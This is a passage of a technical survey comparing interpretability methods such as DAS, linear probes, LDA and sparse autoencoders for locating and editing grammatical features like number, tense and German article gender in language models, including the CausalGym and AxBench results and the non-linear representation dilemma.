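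The choice of position may also matter. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Features in LLMs* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2025), an earlier version of the work, added vectors at every position in Llama-3-1B. The vectors from the two kinds of prime differed most at the end of the first object, where the model has to predict either "to" or a second object. The 2026 experiments use only the verb position, so they may have missed an error signal that takes effect later.

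### Editing the model's own activations

The researchers edited a vector and then added it to Llama's activations, so their results show that verb bias in that vector can affect a sentence with another verb. The results do not show that Llama relies on the same direction to choose a structure after "brought" in ordinary text. One could test that by editing the activation at "brought" directly, with no added vector, and checking whether the preference moves to the chosen value. One could also remove the error signal while the model reads a real prime and check whether the inverse frequency effect disappears.

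Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited activations in this way in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, though for facts rather than grammar. They looked for directions along which the activations vary with the model's answers about properties such as birth years and populations. Shifting the activations around a person's name along a "birth year" direction made Llama-2-13B give later or earlier years, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between the size of the edit and the year it gave.

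The answers did not change in proportion to the edit. For the German town of Zittau, the first step along a "population" direction changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 10 million. A regression can find a direction that orders the values correctly without predicting how far an edit will move the output. The method for verb bias has the same weakness because it assumes a single direction that is linear on the regression scale, so editing the activations until the regression predicts 0.8 might not give the model a preference of 0.8.

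Heinzerling and Inui also found large side effects. In Llama-2-13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the target property and 0.58 for other properties. Some of these side effects are reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later. The experiments on verb bias measured only the balance between two sentences. Like the log odds-ratio, this measure can't show whether changing a verb's bias also disturbed its meaning.

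## How the methods compare on the same tasks

The results so far come from different models, sentences and measures, so they can't show which method finds the most effective direction. Arora and colleagues built CausalGym to compare several methods on the same sentences with the same edit.

### Twenty-nine tasks

CausalGym has 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from SyntaxGym, an older test set. Each task consists of minimal pairs and the word that should follow each member of a pair.

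| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The [guard/guards] behind the managers [is/are] |
| Licensing | 7 | [No/The] consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown [any/some] |
| Garden paths | 6 | While the students dressed [comma/no comma] the comedian [was/for] |
| Clause type | 4 | [While the/The] lawyers lost the plans [they/full stop] |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know [that/what] the uncle grabbed [him/full stop] |

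Only seven tasks involve grammatical features as this report defines them. Three test subject–verb number agreement, three test number in words like "themselves", and one tests the gender of pronouns. The other tasks concern sentence structure, or words such as "any" that need a negative context.

The researchers used nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For every task, layer and position, each method used 400 training examples to find one direction. The researchers then swapped the value along that direction between the two sentences of a pair, as in DAS, and measured the log odds-ratio on 100 new examples. A method's score is its effect at the best position in each layer, averaged over the layers. The score therefore favors methods that work in every layer, although editing a model requires only one effective layer and position.

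The table shows the results for Pythia-1b, which has 1 billion parameters. The last column averages the three subject–verb tasks.

| Direction | All 29 tasks | Subject–verb number |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 5.91 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.92 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.94 |
| 2-means clustering | 2.13 | 0.40 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 0.37 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 1.20 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 |
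| *Whole activation swapped* | 4.23 | 4.95 |

For grammatical number, the gap between DAS and the probe is much smaller than the gap between their overall averages. The DAS average is high largely because of its scores on garden paths and clause types. In the example with the comedian, DAS scored 21.13, meaning its swap typically changed the odds between "was" and "for" by a factor of more than a billion. Swapping the whole activation changed them by a factor of about 60.

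The two methods that need no labels, 2-means and principal components, are nearly useless for number, probably because the choice of noun varies more than its number. They do better on tasks such as "No" versus "The", where little else varies at that position. LDA does better than both on number but remains far behind the difference in means.

### The control with "dog" and "give"

Of these methods, only DAS uses the model's output to choose a direction. To find out how much this helps, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct next words in each task with "dog" and "give". In the gender task, for example, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". No rule of English connects these words to the sentences, so a direction that makes the model produce them as the task requires does not reflect grammar the model has learned.

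They subtracted the effect on this control from the effect on the real task and called the result selectivity. Selectivity follows the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes, and does not measure an edit's side effects on other grammatical features.

| Direction in Pythia-1b | All 29 tasks | Subject–verb number |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4.24 | 6.59 |
| DAS | 3.34 | 4.27 |
| Difference in means | 3.09 | 5.23 |
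| *Whole activation swapped* | 4.29 | 6.53 |

DAS now falls behind the probe in every model with 160 million parameters or more, but stays slightly ahead in the three smaller models.

However, the control affects the methods differently. DAS can learn a new direction for "dog" and "give", but a probe's direction stays the same because the sentences fall into the same two classes. The control therefore shows how much DAS can gain by fitting arbitrary words, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction is closer to the one the model uses.

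The words "dog" and "give" are also a poor choice for testing number. The subtraction raises several scores, so the swap must have shifted the balance between the two words in the wrong direction. This would happen if "give", itself a plural verb form, was the assigned answer for singular subjects. Two words with no number, such as "of" and "very", would make a cleaner control.

The control lowers the DAS score by an average of 7.4 across all tasks, but by only 1.6 for subject–verb number. Fitting arbitrary words therefore seems to explain much less of the effect on number than of the effect on garden paths.

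### Effects in untrained models

Arora and colleagues also applied DAS to Pythia-1b at different stages of training, on one task involving the word "any" and another involving a filler and a gap. DAS had an effect even at the start, when the weights were still random. *Interpretability at Scale* had reported a similar result.

An untrained model has learned no grammar, but it gives different words different starting vectors. The activations at "that" and "who" therefore differ, and the random later layers respond to almost any change. Gradient descent can therefore find a direction that turns the difference between the activations into a difference in the output. This direction may also work on the test sentences, which were new but came from the same templates and a limited stock of words.

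An effect above zero is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything. A better test is whether the effect is much larger than in the same model before training. Swapping the whole activation is another check, since an untrained model has not learned to predict "are" after "authors".

The problem seems to change the strength of the effect more than its location. DAS and the probes largely agreed on which positions mattered most in each layer of the trained model.

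*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) repeated the comparison for all 29 tasks in six small models. DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation in all 174 combinations of task and model, typically twice as large. The paper also notes that CausalGym picks each method's best position using the same pairs it then scores, which makes the scores somewhat too high. The paper compares its results with the published ones on only ten tasks, those "that the released code reads correctly". The published averages over all 29 tasks are therefore best treated as approximate.

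Later studies of grammar have kept DAS but added controls. Boguraev and colleagues chose it for their work on fillers and gaps partly because it ranked first in CausalGym, and they tested the directions it found on constructions left out of training. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) uses DAS to study limits on where fillers can come from. It subtracts the effect in a control condition and averages over five training runs.

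### Why LDA did so poorly

LDA scored barely above a random direction in CausalGym, yet Klerings and colleagues used a variant of it to steer tense in over 90% of free sentences. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | CausalGym | Tense and aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | Σ⁺μ, separately for each value |
| Training examples | 400 per task | 348 per tense, 261 per aspect |
| Entries per activation | 128 (Pythia-14M) to 4,096 (Pythia-6.9B) | 4,096 (Llama), 3,584 (Qwen) |
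| Edit | swap in the other sentence's value | add a vector of tuned length |
| Layers | average over all | best one |
| Measure | log odds-ratio | share of outputs with the target value |

A shortage of data may explain LDA's low scores, because LDA needs the covariance matrix Σ, which is hard to estimate from fewer examples than an activation has entries. But the tense study had the same shortage, and LDA scored only 0.11 in Pythia-14M, compared with 1.04 for the difference in means, even though there were 400 examples for 128 entries. The shortage may be worse than it looks, though, because the activation at "guard" depends only on "The guard". At that position, 400 sentences provide no more distinct activations than there are nouns.

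Neither study tested why the results differ, but the kind of edit could plausibly explain it. LDA favours directions in which activations of the same class hardly vary. Such a direction can separate the classes well even if their values along it are close together, in which case a swap moves the activation only a little.

Suppose the class means differ by (2, 0.1), and within a class the two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The second entry separates the classes better, because its means are 10 standard deviations apart instead of 2. LDA therefore points almost entirely along it, at about (0.002, 1). If later layers respond to the sum of the two entries, the edits change that sum as follows:

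| Direction | Swap | Adding 25 units |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2.1 | 26 |
| LDA | 0.1 | 25 |

LDA has a twentieth of the effect of the difference in means when swapping, but nearly the same effect when steering, because the researcher chooses the size of the steering step.

This may also explain why the probes did so much better than LDA, although both are linear classifiers. Arora and colleagues found that probes worked best with a heavy penalty on large weights, and left open why. In the loss for logistic regression given earlier, setting the gradient to zero yields

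w = (1/(2αN)) Σ (y − p) h.

If the penalty α is very large, w is close to zero and the probe gives every sentence a probability p of about one half. With equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, the sum then reduces to

w ≈ (μ₁ − μ₀) / (8α),

which has the same direction as the difference in means. The results fit this. In Pythia-14M, probes with the heaviest penalty tested scored 1.05, almost the same as the 1.04 for the difference in means. In Pythia-70M, the best penalty raised the probe's score from 1.72 to 2.70, above the 2.12 for the difference in means, so a compromise between separating the classes and following their averages can beat both extremes.

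To test whether the kind of edit explains LDA's poor score, one could apply both LDA formulas with both kinds of edit to the same sentences.

### SAEs, averages and prompting

CausalGym does not include sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *AxBench* compares them with other methods on 500 concepts, which come from the labels of SAE features and include topics such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* has no separate results for grammar.

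Each method that needed training data had 144 examples per concept. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one reduces it sharply. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, along with how well each direction detected the concept in new text.

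| Method | Steering | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA trains a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1 learns one direction that both detects the concept and, when added to activations, makes suitable answers more likely. Like DAS, it is trained on the model's output and has the best score among methods that edit along a direction. But training on the output doesn't guarantee a high score, since another vector trained that way scored only 0.026.

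The probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the probe was much worse at steering, although it had outperformed the difference in means in CausalGym. The benchmark tuned the steering strength for each concept, so a larger step evidently does not make every direction that separates the classes well effective for steering. This limits the explanation for LDA above. These probes may have done worse than those in CausalGym partly because they were trained without a penalty on large weights, but the edits and the concepts also differ.

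The SAE's low score is partly due to poor labels, since a feature labelled "plural nouns" may respond to something else. When the researchers instead chose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got better results by matching SAE features to the topic tags of posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their SAE edits scored nearly as high as LoRA but lower than prompting. However, they kept only the best-matching pairs of features and tags, whereas someone studying grammatical number can't switch to a topic that the SAE represents well.

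Prompting is a useful baseline for anyone who only wants text in the past tense, but it can't show where a model stores tense because it changes only the input.

Other recent benchmarks don't cover grammatical features either. *MIB* (2025) uses tasks such as arithmetic and facts about places. DAS did best on that benchmark, and neither SAE features nor principal components did better than individual neurons. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a non-linear extension of DAS outperformed it, but the organisers warn that the success of such methods is harder to interpret because they are highly expressive.

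For grammar, CausalGym and its re-examination remain the broadest comparison, but neither covers SAEs, erasure or editing with a probe's gradient. Canby and colleagues compared erasure with gradient edits, but only for number in BERT, and they mostly scored the results with probes. Few studies provide material for a broader comparison, since only 19% of the syntax studies reviewed in *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) use interventions.

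### What each method needs

The table lists what each method requires to find a place or direction. "Outputs" refers to the model's next-word probabilities.

| Method | Labels | Minimal pairs | Outputs | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | no | no | one run per sentence, then a small regression |
| Difference in means | yes | no, but they help | no | one run per sentence |
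| LDA | yes | no | no | the same, plus inverting a covariance matrix |
| INLP | yes | no | no | often dozens of probes per layer |
| LEACE | yes | no | no | one run per sentence, then one formula |
| Principal components, 2-means | only to interpret the result | no | no | one run per sentence |
| Activation patching | next words to compare | yes | yes | one extra run for every place tested |
| Attribution patching | next words to compare | yes | yes | two runs and one backward pass per pair |
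| DAS | next words to produce | yes | yes | repeated runs and backward passes for every place |
| SAE | only to choose features | no, but they help | not for training | activations from millions of tokens |

All of these methods need access to a model's activations, which prompting doesn't.

In CausalGym, DAS took 100 training steps for each combination of task, layer and position. The full benchmark, including the methods that need less compute, took about 400 hours of computing. Training an SAE takes more compute initially, but the same SAE can be used for number, tense and gender, whereas a probe or DAS must be trained separately for each.

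Newer methods may relax these requirements. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) train a subspace from a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. Their method pairs prompts at random and takes the expected answers from the model's own outputs, even when those are wrong. It performed about as well as DAS-style training on *MIB*'s tasks. For grammatical number, the list might contain only "is" and "are", but Muratore and Mathis did not test grammar.

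## Whether a grammatical feature is a single linear direction

Most of the methods so far look for one direction per grammatical feature, and they usually return one even if the model encodes the feature in some other way. The assumption that a feature is a single direction can be wrong in at least four ways, which would produce different experimental results.

| What the model does instead | What an experiment would show |
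|---|---|
| Uses several dimensions | Swapping one direction changes the output partly. Swapping two or three together works as well as swapping the whole activation. |
| Encodes the feature non-linearly | Swapping the whole activation changes the output, but no small subspace does. |
| Encodes it separately for each word class or construction | A direction works where it was found and fails elsewhere. |
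| Stores associations between words and contexts | An edit carries over to other sentences with the same words, but not to other words with the same grammar. |

None of these signs is conclusive. INLP removes dozens of directions for number even where a single direction might encode it. A linear edit may fail only because another word in the sentence also shows the subject's number. A model that marks plural and leaves singular unmarked can still use one direction, with singular at zero. The third failure has the best evidence for grammatical features, since BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs.

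### Several dimensions

Tense has three main values, so it could need two dimensions. If past, present and future lie on a line in that order, moving an activation halfway from past to future should produce the present. If they form a triangle, the halfway point should lie to one side of the present. Klerings and colleagues found three clusters for tense, which fits both arrangements.

A triangle of tenses would pose little problem for the linear picture, because each tense could still have its own direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) set a stricter criterion for when that picture fails. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if it can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into simpler parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like separate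 directions for different dog breeds. By this definition, three tenses with one direction each are reducible.

A feature whose values lie on a circle is not a single linear direction. A point on the circle has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so if the first is 1, the second must be 0. The two coordinates depend on each other however one rotates the circle.

Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes by grouping the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how similar their directions are. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many similar directions instead of combining two directions, because of its sparsity penalty. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted them, which revealed circles for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these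 models use the circles to add days to a weekday or months to a month.

Days and months repeat, but grammatical features such as number, gender and tense have no natural cycle, so there is little reason to expect circles for them. Engels and colleagues also point out that their circles lie in a two-dimensional linear subspace. DAS with two directions could therefore swap a circular feature.

### German articles

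Word associations are hard to tell apart from grammar in English, where "are" nearly always goes with a plural subject. German articles make the difference easier to see. The word for "the" depends on the gender of its noun and on its case, but six forms have to serve twelve combinations:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
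| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

In German, "der" marks a masculine subject, as in "der Mann" (the man), but "der Frau" means "to the woman" or "of the woman". Suppose an edit makes a model replace "der" with "die" before masculine subjects. If the edit changes the model's representation of gender, it should not replace the "der" in "der Frau", because "Frau" is already feminine. If it changes an association with the word "der", it might replace "der" in both cases.

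Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, ran this test on six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They used a method that Drechsel and Herbold had introduced in *GRADIEND* (2025). It learns a direction along which to change the model's weights, whereas the methods described so far change activations and leave the weights alone. For the masculine and feminine nominative, it works like this:

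1. Hide the article in sentences from German Wikipedia that call for "der" or "die" in the nominative.
2. For each sentence, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, once with the right article as the target and once with the other one.
3. Subtract the second gradient from the first. The difference indicates how the weights would have to change for the model to prefer one article over the other.
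4. Train a small network that compresses the gradient g for the wrong article into one number, x = tanh(w · g + c), and rebuilds the difference from it as xd + e. Here w, c, d and e are learned.
5. Set x to 1 or −1 and add a small multiple of xd + e to the model's weights.

Step 4 takes the gradient for the wrong article as input because the models usually give the right article a probability close to 1, which makes its gradient close to zero.

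The training data also include the other ten combinations. For these, both targets are the correct article, so the difference is zero. Drechsel and colleagues describe this as a constraint against changing other combinations, but it only trains the small network to output x = 0 for those sentences. In step 5 the researchers set x themselves and change the weights for every sentence, so the training does not limit how the edit affects the other combinations.

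### Spill-over to other combinations

The edits affected combinations they were not trained on. The table shows by how many percentage points three edits from "der" to "die" raised the probability of "die" in GermanBERT. The number after the slash is Cohen's d, the average change divided by the spread of the probabilities.

| Edit trained on | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Sentences without articles |
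|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine to feminine, nominative | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.01 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Dative to accusative, feminine | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.24 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.02 |
| Genitive to accusative, feminine | 0.66 / 0.32 | 1.40 / 0.37 | 1.85 / 0.47 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

All the changes in the first three columns of results are statistically significant. They are tiny because the researchers allowed only edits that kept at least 99% of the model's performance on sentences without articles. None of these average changes is nearly large enough to replace one article with another.

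The opposite edit, from "die" to "der" in the nominative, gives a clearer test because the two explanations predict opposite results. If the edit made feminine nouns more masculine in general, "der" should become less likely in the feminine dative, where a masculine noun would take "dem", and in the feminine genitive, where it would take "des". If the edit promoted the word "der" itself, that word should become more likely there. Drechsel and colleagues found an increase in every model except Llama.

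The same edit also raised the probability of "des" in the masculine and neuter genitive. A shift away from feminine would do that, since masculine and neuter nouns share "des", but promoting the word "der" would not. The edit therefore seems to act partly on gender and partly on the two words themselves.

### Could the shared words explain it?

Drechsel and colleagues also compared which weights the edits change most. For each edit, they listed the 1,000 weights with the largest entries in d, then measured how much the lists overlapped among edits between the same two articles. Averaged over the six models, the highest overlap within a group was between 75% and 90%, depending on the pair of articles. In a control group of edits between four different articles, the highest overlap was 39%. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations rather than determining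 articles purely by rule.

Much of this overlap would occur even in a model that followed the rules perfectly. Let h be the last vector before the model scores the words, and u(word) the vector stored for each word. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is

−u(target) + Σ p(word) u(word).

The sum is the same for both targets, so subtracting the gradient for "die" from the one for "der" leaves

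u(die) − u(der).

The training signal starts at the output as the same vector whether the sentence needs "der" for a masculine subject or for a feminine recipient, so at that point it does not distinguish gender or case. The signal changes as it passes back through the network, depending on the sentence, but weights near the output should be similar for any two edits between "der" and "die".

The same reasoning applies to the spill-over. A model might compute gender and case correctly and only then look up the article. An edit that favours "die" over "der" at the lookup would affect every sentence that calls for "der", even though the model has memorised only the table of articles.

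The control group does not show whether the models have an abstract gender feature. It covers the accusative and dative of feminine and neuter nouns, whose articles are "die", "das", "der" and "dem". Two of its edits, "die" to "das" and "der" to "dem", both change feminine to neuter but have no article in common. If a model has an abstract gender feature, the top weights for these two edits should overlap. The published figure is the highest overlap for any pair in the group, so these two share at most 28% of their top weights in the three German encoder models and at most 52% in the others. That is low compared with the edits that share articles, but a model with an abstract gender feature could produce the same result, because the two edits also promote different words. Comparing only weights in the early layers would be a fairer test.

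"Memorised" is also ambiguous here, because a model could store whole phrases or only the gender of each noun. Every speaker of German has to memorise that "Tisch" (table) is masculine, and the rule requires combining that gender with the noun's case. Invented nouns would separate the two possibilities. A model that has read "der Blorf" as a subject and then writes "dem Blorf" for a recipient can't be relying on a stored phrase. Drechsel and colleagues mention earlier studies with invented words, which found that even strong models generalise unevenly.

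Their experiments therefore show that the edits follow particular words as well as grammar, but not that the models store articles phrase by phrase. Six forms of one word also can't support their broader suggestion that more complex grammatical systems must be memorised too because even this small and regular one does not follow strict rules.

Evidence from other languages suggests that models represent different languages' grammar in a shared way. Brinkmann and colleagues found dictionary features for gender that were shared across languages. Associations with particular words would not explain this, since articles mostly have different forms in different languages. The overlap was also greater for grammatical features that occur in more languages, such as number. But these results rest largely on probes.

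### The added prediction head

Two of the six models, GermanGPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, process text from left to right. A German article comes before its noun, so these models must often predict the article before reaching any text that reveals the gender. Drechsel and colleagues therefore added a special token for the hidden article and trained a small classifier to predict which of the six forms it was, keeping the rest of the model fixed. The classifier uses the average of the final activations at the next three tokens in GermanGPT-2 and the next five in Llama.

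The gradients in these two models show how the weights would have to change for this classifier to predict a different article. Llama does not use this classifier when it generates text. Drechsel and colleagues describe the classifiers' accuracy as modest for only six options. The learned number x also separated the two directions of change less cleanly in these models, where its correlation with the intended labels was 50% to 71%, than in the three German encoders, where it was 81% to 99%.

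This also weakens a tentative finding about model size. Llama showed less spill-over than the other models, which might mean that larger models memorise less. But Llama is also one of the two models with an added classifier, and the only one whose classifier averages over five tokens. The other four models fill in blanks by design, so they don't have this problem.

### When the map can be non-linear

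If linear directions can miss a feature, one could allow more flexible encodings by replacing the rotation in DAS with any invertible function φ, including a neural network. The rest of the method would stay the same.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the method uninformative. Under five assumptions, some φ will match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task:

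- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

Suppose we want to show that a model chooses between "is" and "are" by checking whether the subject begins with a vowel. Since every sentence has its own activation, φ can map each activation to a pair that identifies the sentence, such as (vowel, sentence 1) or (consonant, sentence 2). Swapping the first entries gives (consonant, sentence 1), which no real sentence produces. The inverse of φ can therefore map this pair to any unused activation, including one that makes the model write the verb we wanted. This works for every swap, so the test succeeds even though the model never checks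 for vowels.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by showing that flexible maps also worked on models that could not do the task. In a small network with random weights, swaps gave the intended answer over 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task. For the task of naming the person who receives something, the researchers tested an algorithm that uses the order of the two names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. In Pythia-410M, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map worked at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

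The linearity assumption matters so much for grammar because it allows an experiment to fail. With an unrestricted map φ, swaps between "is" and "are" are certain to succeed, so their success is not evidence of how the model handles number. A rotation, which is linear, does fail for most of the layers, positions and random directions that researchers have tried. When it fails, the model may not have the feature there, or it may encode the feature non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

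### Replies based on generalisation

The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but it does not show that anyone can learn φ from a limited sample or that φ will work on new sentences. In the example, φ needs a separate entry for each sentence. Sutter and colleagues found that their non-linear maps failed when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in training.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build their reply on this. They accept the theorem and compare it to older philosophical arguments that, under a loose enough definition, every physical system carries out every computation. They are even willing to say that a network matched by a contrived φ implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but such a match lacks explanatory value. We want an account of a model to predict what it will do with sentences we have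 not tested, and a map that has little to do with how the model works is unlikely to predict this.

By this standard, the strongest results on grammar are those that carried over to new material, such as directions for number that worked in other languages and with other verbs. The standard does not require linearity. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the length of a vector, which no single direction captures. When they wrote, they knew of no research showing that a pretrained large language model uses a non-linear representation in this way. Canby and colleagues' results for the lower layers of BERT are only tentative evidence of a less linear encoding of number.

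### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting φ to linear functions does not remove the problem entirely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trained a linear map to make Pythia-1b follow a rule that English doesn't have, in which the gender of a singular subject decides the number of the verb:

- The man next to the counter **is**
- The woman next to the counter **are**

Their map adds one step to the usual rotation, an arbitrary linear transformation of the first two coordinates. This lets the swap measure the difference between two sentences along one vector, a, and move the activation along another, v:

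b′ = b + [a · (s − b)] v, where a · v = 1.

In ordinary DAS, a and v are the same vector of length 1. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for men and 1 for women. Suppose also that the second is −5 for any singular subject, and that the model produces a plural verb when it is above 0. The base is "the man" at (−1, −5), and the source is "the woman" at (1, −5).

| Kind of map | a | v | Edited activation | Verb |
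|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −4) | is |
| Rotation and linear step | (1, 0.1) | (0, 10) | (−1, 15) | are |

The rotation can turn only half of the difference in gender into a change in number, but the extra step can magnify that change as much as necessary. In Pythia, the more flexible map made gender control the verb across layers, while the rotation had a weaker effect. A second theorem in the paper shows that rotations can also produce false features, under stricter conditions. This requires only one direction that separates the sentences and another that affects the output. Unlike the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, it doesn't require a direction that is normally inactive.

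Sutter and colleagues suggest a way to recognise such cases. They moved activations to every point on a grid over the two coordinates and recorded which verb form was more likely at each point. With the invented rule, sentences about men and women were separated along one diagonal, while the verb form changed along the other. When they trained the same kind of map on real number agreement, activations for singular subjects already lay in the region where singular verbs were more likely, and those for plural subjects lay in the plural region.

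The check would also help ordinary studies of number. Solinsky and Pakhomov require a dictionary feature to differ clearly between singular and plural sentences. A direction that combines an unused trace of number with an unrelated way of changing the verb would meet that requirement, but these two components would point in different directions on the grid.
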